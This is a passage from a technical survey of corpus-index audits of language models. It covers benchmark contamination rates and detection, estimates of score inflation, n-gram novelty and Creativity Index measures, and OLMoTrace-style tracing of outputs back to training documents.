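The 10 percent for AIME-2024 is three problems out of 30. The Pile and DCLM-baseline could not have contained any of the problems, because their text dates from before the competition. For a few benchmarks, the paper's detailed counts differ from its summary. For example, it gives both 341 and 326 dirty items per 1,000 for ARC-Challenge in DCLM-baseline. A low dirty rate does not rule out partial overlap. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, had no dirty items in DCLM-baseline but 341 suspicious ones.

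SQuAD's contamination rate rose from 2.7 to 33 percent between two crawls a month apart, so a rate describes one corpus rather than the web in general. The DCLM-baseline figures apply almost directly to OLMo 2, which trained mostly on that corpus, but they are much weaker evidence about a model with private training data. Xu and colleagues run an online bulletin of these rates. They plan to update it with new crawls, and users can submit benchmarks.

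The SQuAD rate is also less alarming than it looks. For reading tests, the audit searched for the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, and a model is given the passage during the test anyway. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) make the same point about BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about passages, where a match on the passage does not reveal the answer.

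To see how often the answer appears along with the question, Xu and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o mini, classify every dirty item. The figures are percentages of dirty items:

| What the corpus contains | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the exact answer | 72.5 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| The question and the answer in other words | 4.5 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
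| The question only | 18.1 | 10.9 | 30.2 |
| An unrelated text (false match) | 3.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Each column adds up to between 97 and 98 percent. The judge read one excerpt of about 850 characters per item, so it would miss an answer key at the bottom of a long page. SQuAD and CoQA, another reading test, account for 28 percent of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline. Every SQuAD answer is a phrase from its passage, so the judge may have counted many of these items as a question with its answer, which would bias the result the other way.

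Test items reach the web by several routes. Some benchmarks take their questions from websites. AIME-2024, for example, uses a site that publishes competition problems. Papers and blogs quote items as examples, and people build new datasets from old benchmarks. Most of the dirty GSM8K items in the January crawl came from a dataset of deliberately wrong solutions, made to test whether models can spot errors. A model trained on that data would see the questions paired with wrong answers.

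Contamination rates from different studies are rarely comparable. Contamination can be tiny as a share of documents but large enough to matter as a share of test items. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing pretraining data, reports 243 contaminated documents in a pool of 62 million and calls the rate negligible. But those documents matched 322 MMLU items, which is about 2 percent of the test set of roughly 14,000 questions if all the items came from it.

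The amount of text searched makes an even bigger difference. Kim and colleagues found matches in DCLM for 0.64 percent of MMLU items, compared with Xu and colleagues' 27.7 percent, even though Kim's team used a looser rule that required just one shared run of 13 words. The main reason is probably that Kim's team searched a sample of at most a million of the 630 million documents in their full DCLM collection.

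### Copies in other words and other languages

Yoneda and colleagues looked for altered copies by using SoftMatcha 2 to compute a softer version of η. Their windows are ten tokens long, and a window counts as found if the corpus contains a phrase with a similarity to it of at least 0.6. They checked 2,564 items from seven benchmarks against FineWeb-Edu. Exact matching marked 338 as dirty, and the soft search found 36 more.

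The researchers read all 36 and judged 29 to be real. Of these, 18 were what they call semantic contamination, in which the wording differs slightly. For example, one MMLU question breaks off before saying how charges flow in direct current, and a page in the corpus has nearly the same sentence, completed with the answer. The other 11 were template leakage, in which the corpus contains the same problem with different numbers. For example, a question from MATH, a set of competition problems, gives the sum and difference of two numbers and asks for the larger one. A page in the corpus contains the same problem with a different sum and difference, followed by the solution.

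Whether template leakage counts as contamination is debatable, because a model that learned the method from a leaked template could solve the problem with any numbers, and the test is arguably meant to measure that ability. The semantic matches are clearer cases, but many differ from the original only in details such as an added comma. SoftMatcha 2 misses most thorough rewordings, so the small number of extra matches doesn't show that paraphrased test items are rare.

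In *WINOWHAT*, Gevers, De Marez and colleagues (2025) used an exact index and a model's judgement to look for the 1,267 validation items of WinoGrande in a corpus. In each item, a model must choose which of two nouns fits a gap in a short text. The researchers used infini-gram to find the longest stretch of each item that occurs in the corpus, and skipped stretches with more than 100 occurrences. They then retrieved 100 tokens of text around each occurrence and asked OpenAI's o1 model whether that text contained the full item.

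This method tolerates small interruptions, such as the line-break codes in academic papers. It found 22 items in RedPajama, each with one copy in an academic paper, and none in the Pile. It still needs an exact match to find the right document, so it would miss a paraphrase that shares only common phrases with the original.

String matching cannot find translations at all. Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, translated three English benchmarks into seven languages and trained models on the translations until they had memorised them. They then gave the models the original English tests. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, in percent:

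| Benchmark | Before | After training on English items | After Spanish | After Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.8 | 98.0 | 80.6 | 71.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 60.8 | 91.6 | 73.3 | 56.2 |
| MathQA (mathematics) | 42.0 | 97.8 | 94.0 | 86.6 |

Contamination in European languages usually raised Llama's scores more than contamination in Asian languages. The drop on ARC-Challenge after contamination in Chinese may come from poor translations, which Llama 3 8B had made itself.

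Memorization tests also missed the translated contamination. One removes a question's answer options and measures how much of them the model can reproduce. On MMLU, the original Llama 3 scored 10 percent, the model trained on the English items 73 percent, and the model trained on the Spanish items 2 percent, so the Spanish-trained model looked cleaner than the original. Yao and colleagues contaminated their models on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how common translated test items are in real training data. An auditor with an index could translate an item and count phrases from the translation, but a translation in the corpus may be worded differently.

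### When a model recites the test

A model's output can reveal contamination that no public index shows. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four recent base models whose training data outsiders cannot search. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. A base model often writes more questions in the same format, and the researchers checked whether these were items from the same test set that were not in the prompt. An item counted only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer.

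ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96.3 percent of HumanEval in this way. In one output it answered problem 66 and then wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling of "example" from the original. The table gives the percentage of items that each model recited from three benchmarks:

| Base model | HumanEval | OpenbookQA | GSM8K |
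|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 85.4 | 80.1 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 0.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 0.0 | 5.1 |

Xu and colleagues found just one dirty HumanEval item in four corpora. A low rate in public web text is poor evidence that a model has not trained on a benchmark, because developers also train on code repositories and purpose-made datasets, and the benchmark's own files are free to download.

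A model's failure to recite benchmark items is also weak evidence that it didn't train on them. DeepSeek's model recited no OpenbookQA items, although between 11 and 30 percent of that benchmark is dirty in each of the four corpora. The model may still have trained on pages containing those items, because models don't store most of their training text word for word.

Even this strict test can produce false positives. All four models appeared to recite 13 to 14 percent of WinoGrande, but many of its items come in nearly identical pairs, so a model given one can write the other by changing a word or two. The researchers therefore did not treat these matches as signs of leakage.

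*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes signs of contamination from post-training. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives AI agents tasks on a computer and grades them with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not specify the singers' ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. When solving tasks normally, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. An automatic judge made these counts, so they are approximate. A pretraining index would not help here, because the hidden tests probably entered the training data after pretraining.

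### When contamination raises a score

The share of contaminated items limits how much contamination can raise a score:

$$\text{inflation} = f \times (a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}})$$

Here *f* is the share of contaminated items, and the two accuracies are the model's scores on those items with and without training on them. If a model trained on DCLM-baseline could answer 60 percent of the contaminated MMLU questions without training on them, and training raised this to 100 percent, its overall score would rise by 0.277 × 40, or about 11 percentage points. Under the same assumptions, the 22 WinoGrande items in RedPajama would inflate a model's WinoGrande score by 0.7 points.

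The index gives a rough estimate of *f*. Researchers can measure the difference in accuracy by contaminating a model on purpose. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 ordinary examples plus three copies of six complete benchmarks. The contaminated model averaged 53.3 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for a model fine-tuned on 15,000 ordinary examples. The gain ranged from 18 points on a 2025 mathematics competition to none on a 2023 one. Fine-tuning on 1.2 million ordinary examples gave a higher average than either, 61.2 percent. A high score therefore does not prove contamination, and the contaminated model still got many questions wrong after three passes over the answers.

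Contamination early in pretraining has more time to fade. *Train Once, Answer All* inserted benchmark questions near the start of a training run and then continued training for five times the standard budget of 20 tokens per parameter. Questions repeated 144 times still had a significant effect at the end, but those with intermediate numbers of repetitions did not. Oddly, the effect was also significant for questions with the fewest repetitions. The paper suggests that this group differed in difficulty from the others.

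*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reviews similar experiments. In one, a team trained models from scratch on either the test questions alone or the questions with their answers, and varied how often this text appeared. In another, researchers added machine translation test sentences and their translations to the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. This inflated scores more for the larger model and for languages with little training text. Results from small models may therefore understate the effect in large ones.

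Naturally occurring contamination is harder to study because nobody chose at random which items to leak. A common method, which OpenAI used for GPT-3, is to compare a model's scores on contaminated and clean items. But questions that many websites repeat may be easier than the rest, so a model might score higher on them even if it had never trained on them.

Gevers and colleagues made this comparison for the 22 WinoGrande items and four LLaMA models. Scores were higher on the contaminated items in every case, but none of the differences was statistically significant (p = 0.054 to 0.267). With only 22 items, chance alone typically moves the accuracy by about ten percentage points, so the test could have detected only a very large effect. Gevers and colleagues also treated RedPajama as LLaMA's training data, although it is an imitation of that data. They acknowledge that researchers can underestimate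 the effect of even minimal contamination, as a 2024 study by Singh and colleagues indicated.

Another approach is to reword the test and see whether scores fall. Gevers and colleagues paraphrased WinoGrande so that the blank came at the end, and every model they tested did worse. LLaMA 65B fell from 77 to 67 percent. Pythia 12B also fell, from 63 to 52 percent, although its training corpus, the Pile, contained none of the items. The paraphrases also required a different scoring method, which may explain part of the drop. A lower score on reworded questions therefore does not by itself show contamination.

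*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, working as a coding agent, solved 83.8 percent of 89 programming tasks in their original form, but 68.0 percent after changes to the requirements or starting code. The model may have overfitted to the original versions, but the changed tasks may also be harder.

Yao and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by making the test easier. They replace the wrong options for each question with correct answers to other questions. Most of these are obviously irrelevant, so a model that understands the question should do better. A contaminated model has learned every option as a correct answer, so it may choose the wrong one. They report that this test exposed the translated contamination that other methods had missed.

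*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* adjusted the scores by counting every recited item as wrong. This lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 percent and moved ERNIE from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3. The adjusted score is a lower limit because it assumes the model could not have answered any recited item unaided.

This assumption is almost certainly too harsh for ERNIE. Its OpenbookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2 percent, but only 14.6 percent of the items could still earn credit. It therefore correctly answered 97 percent of the items it had not recited, compared with 99 percent of those it had. On GSM8K the figures were about 86 and 92 percent. ERNIE may have been able to answer most of the questions without training on them, or it may have trained on the other items too without reciting them, and the adjusted scores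 can't show which.

The most direct test is to remove the contaminated text and train again. Kim and colleagues did this to check that contamination was not behind their main result, which links benchmark scores to a corpus's word frequencies. From 630 million DCLM documents they deleted every one that shared a run of 13 words with any of 12 benchmarks. That was 0.13 percent of the collection, or about 820,000 documents. They selected training text from the rest by three different methods and trained a model with 1.34 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens of each selection. The table shows the average accuracy on seven benchmarks, in percent:

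| Selection method | Original data | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.3 | 58.8 |
| Matching the benchmarks' word frequencies | 62.4 | 62.2 |
| DSIR, an older selection method | 59.4 | 59.9 |

Two of the three averages rose slightly, and none changed by more than the normal variation between random seeds. Kim and colleagues also tried removing the contaminated test items instead of changing the training data. For DCLM, this removed 161 of 36,934 items, or 0.4 percent, and hardly changed the gap between the first two methods.

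The retraining result is good evidence that contamination did not noticeably inflate these averages, but the conditions made a large effect unlikely. Few test items were contaminated, and the models were small. Each selection kept only a fifth of the documents, so the randomly selected data contained only about a fifth of the contaminated ones. The seven benchmarks also did not include MMLU, for which Kim and colleagues found more matches than for most of the others. A larger model trained several times on a corpus with many copies of the test questions could gain far more.

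## Novelty of outputs

To find out whether a model's writing is new, an auditor can look up every part of it in the training corpus. The usual measure is n-gram novelty, the share of a text's n-grams that do not occur in the corpus:

$$\text{novelty}(n) = \frac{\text{number of n-grams in the text with a count of zero}}{\text{number of n-grams in the text}}$$

Merrill and colleagues illustrate n-gram novelty with a toy corpus of two words, "hello" and "world", in which each letter is a token. Suppose a model writes "lloyd". One of the five letters, "y", is missing from the corpus, so novelty at n = 1 is 1/5. Two of the four pairs of adjacent letters, "oy" and "yd", are missing, so novelty at n = 2 is 2/4. Novelty is 2/3 at n = 3 and 2/2 at n = 4.

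Their suffix automaton also gives the length of the longest match ending at each token. For "lloyd" these lengths are 1, 2, 3, 0 and 1, with an average of 1.4. An n-gram is new exactly when the longest match at its last token is shorter than *n*, so these lengths are enough to compute novelty for every *n*. The longest match in the whole text is also worth reporting, because one copied page among a hundred new ones barely changes the novelty rate.

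### Why the figure needs a human comparison

Almost no text is original at n = 2. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, and the Pile has 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokenizer, or more than 100 tokens for every possible pair. Most pairs a writer would use therefore already appear in it.

When *n* is large, almost all the *n*-grams in a new text are novel, because the number of plausible strings multiplies with each token. Merrill and colleagues assume that nine tokens in ten carry at least 1.8 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among 3.5 equally likely tokens. On that assumption, there are roughly as many plausible strings of about 23 tokens as there are positions in the Pile, so nearly every longer string in new text should be novel.

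A novelty of 93 percent at n = 10 therefore means little without a score for human writing of the same kind. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when 50-character strings from models' answers to ordinary requests were searched for on the web, explanatory writing overlapped three to ten times as much as creative writing. Comparing a model's encyclopaedia entry with a human short story would mostly measure the difference in genre.

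The human text should also be newer than the corpus. Merrill and colleagues first used the Pile's validation set, which its makers had held out from training. A quarter of the documents shared a run of 50 tokens with the training data, and 2.4 percent occurred there in full. Compared with this set, Pythia's text looked more original for runs of every length. The researchers therefore switched to Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff date.

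Overlap of this kind is common in held-out text and tends to be concentrated in a minority of passages. *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?* (2026) reports that 11.0 percent of the 13-token sequences in its held-out text also occurred in the training split, compared with 1.0 percent of the 50-token sequences. All of the 50-token matches were in about a fifth of the passages.

### Novelty in Pythia's output

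Merrill and colleagues generated 500 documents of 1,000 tokens from each of eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. By default they used no prompt. The table compares the largest model with the newer human text:

| Length of string | Novel in human text | Novel in Pythia 12B's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 5% | 8% |
| 10 tokens | 98% | 93% |
| 100 tokens | 100% | 99% |

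Pythia's strings of up to four tokens were slightly more novel than those in human writing, but its longer strings were less novel. At 10 tokens, 7 percent of Pythia's strings occurred in the Pile, compared with 2 percent of human ones. In 2021, McCoy and colleagues found the opposite pattern in smaller models trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

Genre may explain part of the gap. Many of Pythia's matches were licences and standard code, which are probably scarce in Reddit posts and scientific papers. One match was a 64-token piece of the Apache software licence that appears 45,000 times in the Pile.

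The next table shows how model size, prompt and temperature affected the length of the longest match at each token. Temperature controls how strongly the program favours probable tokens. At 1 it samples from the model's probabilities, and at 0 it always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding).

| Text | Average match (tokens) | Longest match (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Human, after the Pile's cutoff | 4.7 | 66 |
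| Pythia 70M | 4.2 | 187 |
| Pythia 1B | 5.1 | 270 |
| Pythia 12B | 6.2 | 376 |
| Pythia 12B, prompted with 100 tokens of training text | 7.6 | 976 |
| Pythia 12B, temperature 0.5 | 14.2 | 983 |

Larger models produced less novel text. The smallest model's matches with the corpus were shorter on average than those in human writing, but one was 187 tokens long, which shows why the maximum matters as well as the average. Prompting with text from training documents hardly changed the novelty rates, but it lengthened the longest copies.

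Temperature had a much stronger effect. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduced novelty at 10 tokens from 93 to 71 percent. At 0 it was 69 percent, but that figure comes from a single text, because the model always writes the same document at that temperature when it has no prompt.

A separate test on the validation set may explain why temperature matters. For strings longer than 10 tokens, Pythia 12B's loss on a token was about half as high when the token completed a string found in the training data as when it turned a familiar string into a new one. A low temperature strengthens this tendency toward familiar continuations. Novelty therefore depends on temperature as well as the model, so figures from studies that used different temperatures are not comparable.

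### The Creativity Index

Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combine matches of different lengths into one number, the Creativity Index. They start with L-uniqueness, the share of a text's words that lie in no matching string of *L* or more words. The index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of lengths:

$$\text{CI} = \sum_{L=5}^{12} \text{uniqueness}(L)$$

The usual string length is 5 to 12 words. Shorter strings are uninformative because they often recur by coincidence, as *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) notes.

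Suppose a 20-word text contains two separate matches, one of eight words and one of five. At L = 5, they cover 13 words, so uniqueness is 7/20 = 0.35. At L = 6 to 8, only the longer match counts, and uniqueness is 12/20 = 0.60. At L = 9 to 12, it is 1. The index is the sum of these values, 0.35 + 3 × 0.60 + 4 × 1 = 6.15 out of a possible 8. *CreativityPrism* (2025), a set of creativity tests for language models, divides the sum by 8, which gives 0.77. Ordinary n-gram novelty at n = 5 would be 69 percent, because 11 of the 16 five-word strings are new. Uniqueness at L = 5 is lower because it excludes every word that a match covers.

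Lu and colleagues looked for matches in RedPajama. They excluded documents that copied, quoted or cited the human text under study, because otherwise a famous novel would score close to zero. They gave the first sentence of a book, poem or speech to models including ChatGPT, LLaMA 2 Chat and OLMo Instruct, and asked for a continuation. On average, the human originals scored 52 percent higher than the models for novels, 31 percent higher for poems and 115 percent higher for speeches.

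These were professional authors and famous speakers, so the result is not evidence about average writers. Classic literature also scored 21.6 percent higher on the index than popular fiction for young adults. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because classic books have more complex themes and richer language, but outdated phrasing would also be rare on today's web.

The size of the human advantage depends heavily on the range of lengths and the corpus. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, scored 150 human story plots and 150 machine-written ones. Measured against a sample of Dolma, the human plots scored 85 percent higher at L = 5 alone, but only 12 percent higher over the range from 5 to 11. Against part of the Pile, the gaps were 38 and 6 percent. The human plots scored higher in all four comparisons, but a claim such as "66 percent more creative", the average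 of the three gaps in the 2024 study, is meaningful only for a stated range of lengths and corpus.

### Post-training and newer models

Lu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards answers people prefer, lowered the index by 30 percent on average. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, instead found that post-training made OLMo 7B's outputs more novel. They checked strings of four to six tokens against OLMo's own pretraining and post-training data. In one-line poems, the share of novel 5-grams rose from 41 percent in the base model to 71 percent in the post-trained one. The share rose by only about four to five percentage points in short stories and practical problems.

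Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that the choice of corpus may explain the disagreement, since the earlier study searched general web text. The prompts and tasks also differed, and their result comes from a single pair of models. It is therefore unclear whether post-training makes models' wording more or less original.

Auditing a closed model requires a proxy corpus, but RedPajama is two years older than GPT-4's knowledge cutoff, so a comparison with it would overstate GPT-4's originality. Lu and colleagues instead had three newer open-weight models continue 150,000 sentences and used the continuations as the corpus. People scored 30 percent higher than GPT-4 for originality against this machine-written text. The comparison shows that GPT-4 writes more like other models than professional authors do, but it is only indirect evidence about how much GPT-4 repeats from its training data.

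The most recent evidence suggests that newer models often produce unusual word combinations. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) compared nine models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family, with human-written film subtitles, Stack Exchange posts and student essays. All nine used more rare n-grams than people did.

Clark and colleagues also paraphrased the models' sentences by translating them into Japanese and back. The originals generally contained more word pairs that were absent from the human reference text than the paraphrases did. One example was "verified red", describing a test. Among the Olmo models, this difference was larger for the instruction-tuned model than for the base model, and larger still for the reasoning model. The researchers suspect that training for mathematics and code rewards dense wording.

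These reference collections are much smaller than a pretraining corpus, so a pair that is missing from them may be common in the training data. The result also concerns very short strings, for which Pythia already scored slightly higher than people, so it does not show that newer models copy fewer long passages. Because rare word pairs are hard to read, novelty of this kind is a fault.

### Novelty and readers' judgements

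In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to judge short expressions from 50 passages of *New Yorker* fiction and 50 passages by two OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, meaningful on its own and fitting in context. The researchers measured an expression's n-gram novelty by how improbable it was under the ∞-gram model of OLMo's training text.

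An increase of one standard deviation in n-gram novelty roughly doubled the odds that a writer would call an expression creative. But about 91 percent of the judgements on the most novel quarter of expressions were negative. The writers marked only 7 percent of expressions as original, so even a useful measure of creativity would produce many false alarms. A quarter of the creative expressions were also below average in n-gram novelty, including "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer praised as vivid and foreboding.

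In the OLMo models' text, more novel expressions were less likely to fit their context, while human text showed no such relation. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found a similar but statistically insignificant tendency. For example, GPT-5's description of a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs" was highly novel, but a writer judged it out of place. For both models, the odds that an expression was creative were about half those for the human authors, though each model contributed only five passages.

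In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested the Creativity Index on 100 human stories from Reddit and 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Its rank correlation with readers' ratings was 0.07 for creativity and no higher than 0.11 for ten related qualities, including originality and surprise.

The study was a hard test for any measure. Each story had about two ratings on average, mostly from non-experts, and 91 percent of the raters were native Italian speakers who could choose to read the stories in translation. RedPajama may also contain some of the Reddit stories, which would lower their scores, but that cannot explain why the correlations were negligible for the machine-written stories too.

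Other results are more favourable. When three expert writers chose between human and machine imitations of famous authors, Saakyan and colleagues found that they tended to prefer those with a higher Creativity Index. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.66 between word rarity alone and human ratings of metaphor novelty. Corpus statistics can therefore track one part of what readers call original, particularly in single words, but they are a poor guide to the merit of a whole story.

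Language models are not a reliable alternative as judges. GPT-5 identified the expressions that writers found original far better than chance, but it was poor at finding the ones that did not fit. In Tutone and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B gave every machine-written story full marks for creativity, while human readers rated human-written and machine-written stories about the same.

### Hard cases

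Nonsense is the simplest way to get a high novelty score. Merrill and colleagues point out that the word "n-gram" repeated four times in a row does not occur in Dolma, so it counts as a novel 4-gram. Pythia 12B's one-line poems had a higher share of novel 6-grams than the human reference lines (75 percent compared with 52 percent) but a lower quality score (0.45 compared with 0.63).

Padmakumar and colleagues therefore combine originality *o* and quality *q*, both between 0 and 1, in a harmonic mean:

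$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2oq}{o+q}$$

A completely original text with a quality of 0.1 gets a combined score of only 0.18. Raising OLMo 7B's temperature first increased the score, then lowered it as the text stopped making sense. The correction for quality depends on the accuracy of the ratings, which came from GPT-4o and correlated moderately with human ratings, at 0.53 to 0.62.

Close paraphrase also scores as highly novel. If someone copies a page and replaces every fifth word with a synonym, every run of five words contains a replacement. Novelty at n = 5 can then reach 100 percent, and the Creativity Index can reach its maximum, even though four-fifths of the words are unchanged.

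Lu and colleagues tried to detect such copying by also counting strings with similar word vectors as matches. For novels, this raised the human advantage over the models from 52 to 102 percent, which suggests that exact matching misses much of the models' borrowing. *CreativityPrism* omits this step because it takes a lot of computation and the result depends on the similarity threshold.

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, compare whole passages by their embeddings, the equivalent of word vectors for longer text. For each model output, they find the most similar passage in the training corpus and divide its similarity to the output by the typical value for human text. A score of 1 means the model's text is as close to the corpus as human writing typically is.

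SmolLM, a family of small open models, scored about 1 when it continued human documents. It scored higher without a prompt, so its text was closer to the training data. This method can detect paraphrases, but independent passages on the same subject may also have similar embeddings, so an auditor still has to read each match.

Low novelty can be appropriate. A licence has to repeat its legal wording, and a physics answer may have to repeat a formula. Davydov and colleagues found that correct solutions to school mathematics problems were closer to the training text than correct answers to general questions, because there are fewer ways to write out a solution. A human baseline from the same genre corrects for this, since a licence written by a lawyer would score as low as one written by a model.

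New ideas can also be expressed in stock phrases. A proof of a famous conjecture might consist largely of phrases that mathematicians use every day. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compares the introductions of 513 accepted and 513 rejected papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, grouped by their scores for soundness and presentation. The average Creativity Index was 0.71 for both accepted and rejected papers. Acceptance is only a rough sign of a new idea, but the result is unsurprising because researchers describe good and bad ideas in the same professional language.

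The index also did not distinguish unconventional from conventional solutions to practical problems, which averaged 0.76 and 0.75 respectively. But the researchers had reworded all the solutions in a consistent style, which would remove most differences that an n-gram measure could detect.

### Which claims the measure supports

Corpus count indexes can show that wording is not new more firmly than they can show that it is. If a 40-word passage from a supposedly new story appears on a page that predates the story, that passage is not new, whatever the novelty rate of the rest. This conclusion needs no human baseline and holds even if the model never trained on the page.

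A high novelty rate supports the claim that a text has few exact matches of a given length in a given corpus, which is narrower than a claim of originality. It is good evidence against extensive word-for-word copying when the model's training data is open, but much weaker evidence when a closed model is checked against a proxy corpus.

Comparisons are safest when only one thing changes. Merrill and colleagues could conclude that a lower temperature makes Pythia repeat more of the Pile because the model, the corpus and the length of the strings stayed the same. Claiming that people are more original than models requires more care, because the writers' skill, the genre, the date and the range of lengths all affect the gap between them.

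An auditor can use the index to find copied wording, but people who know the field have to judge whether a text is creative or its ideas are new, because no count is evidence of either.

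## Tracing an output to training text

A novelty score measures how much of an output is missing from the corpus. An auditor who wants to know where the rest came from needs the documents themselves. For Ai2's models, OLMoTrace shows training documents beside the passages of an answer that match them. An exact match is poor evidence that a document caused the model to write the answer, and methods that estimate a document's effect on a model often select quite different documents.

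### How OLMoTrace finds its matches

For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 chat model, OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of the index, including text from mid-training and post-training. It looks for maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the data and cannot be extended without losing the match. To keep the spans readable, Liu and colleagues also required that a span not begin or end in the middle of a word, and that it contain a full stop or line break only at its end.

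An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the tests, contains about 105,000 different stretches, too many to look up one by one. The program instead searches once for each starting token, looking up all the text from that token to the end of the answer. The corpus almost never contains that text, but the search still finds where it would belong in the sorted list of suffixes. The suffix that shares the longest opening with the text must be next to that place, so the program only has to compare the text with the two neighbours.

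Suppose a model trained on the six-word corpus "the cat sat the cat ran" writes "sat the cat sat". The program first searches for all four words. Among the corpus's sorted suffixes, they would fall between "sat the cat ran" and "the cat ran". The output shares its first three words with the former and none with the latter, so the longest match from the first word is "sat the cat". The longest match from the second word is "the cat sat". The matches from the last two words, "cat sat" and "sat", lie inside "the cat sat", so the program drops them and keeps two maximal spans.

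The program needs 960 disk reads per token, because it searches 12 shards in 40 steps each, with two reads per step. On disks that allow 80,000 reads a second, the reads for an average answer would take 5.5 seconds. In a test on 98 conversations, finding the spans and fetching the documents took 4.46 seconds on average.

Most answers contain many stock phrases, so the program keeps only one span for every 20 tokens, or 23 for an average answer. It chooses the spans with the smallest product of token frequencies:

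$$\prod_{i} p(t_i)$$

Here $p(t_i)$ is the share of training tokens that are $t_i$. Six tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus give a product of 10⁻¹². Three tokens that each make up a hundred-thousandth give 10⁻¹⁵, so the program ranks this phrase higher even though it is shorter, because its tokens are rarer. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest spans. Switching to token frequencies raised the share of top-ranked documents that were relevant from 57 to 64 percent.

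For each remaining span, the program fetches up to 10 documents, chosen at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight and combines excerpts from the same document. Finally, it ranks the documents with BM25, which scores each one by the words it shares with the user's prompt and the model's answer, giving rare words more weight.

OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the results for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. The top-ranked document scored 1.82 on average and the top five scored 1.50. A human expert had given results from an earlier version of the program 1.90 and 1.43, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed fairly well with the expert's, with a correlation of 0.73. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o's ratings to tune the program, so the final scores may be slightly too high. The scores also measure only whether a document is on the right topic. A page about the side effects of breast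 cancer treatment would score 2 for a question about breast cancer symptoms, whether or not it had affected the model.

### Sentence ends, merged spans and renamed code

Barmina and colleagues found that Ai2 had released only part of OLMoTrace's code, so they rebuilt the program from its description. They compared it with SimpleTrace, their own program for tracing large batches of text. Both programs found the correct longest match in all 19,080 tests and the source of all 192 passages taken directly from training documents.

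SimpleTrace traced 64 passages through the Olmo 3 index in 7.4 seconds, while the rebuilt OLMoTrace took 141 seconds. Part of the speedup comes from reusing earlier results. If "sat the cat" matches starting at one word, "the cat" must match starting at the next, so the program can often skip the full search. The comparison doesn't show how fast Ai2's own service is, because that runs on different hardware.

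The two programs highlighted almost the same tokens in short sentences but differed more on text that a model had written. In that text, both programs highlighted about 75 percent of the tokens that at least one of them highlighted. They differed mainly because SimpleTrace lets a span continue past the end of a sentence, which explains 88 percent of the tokens that only SimpleTrace highlighted. OLMoTrace splits a copied paragraph into separate sentences and may fetch different documents for each, so a user can easily miss that one page contains the whole paragraph.

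Merging can cause the opposite error. In the cat example, "sat the cat" and "the cat sat" overlap, so OLMoTrace would highlight "sat the cat sat" as a single passage, although the corpus never contains those four words in a row. SimpleTrace merges two spans only if the combined text occurs in the corpus. OLMoTrace users can make the same check by using infini-gram to count occurrences of the whole highlighted passage.

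Small changes to the wording are a bigger problem. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) took fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code, replaced some of the recurring names with random strings, and tested how highly OLMoTrace and their own hybrid method ranked the original. They used the mean reciprocal rank, which averages the scores of all the searches. A search scores 1 if the original comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 0 if it is missing.

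| Fragment length | OLMoTrace | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 0.261 | 0.105 |
| 15 tokens | 0.314 | 0.350 |
| 60 tokens | 0.443 | 0.896 |
| 480 tokens | 0.673 | 0.993 |

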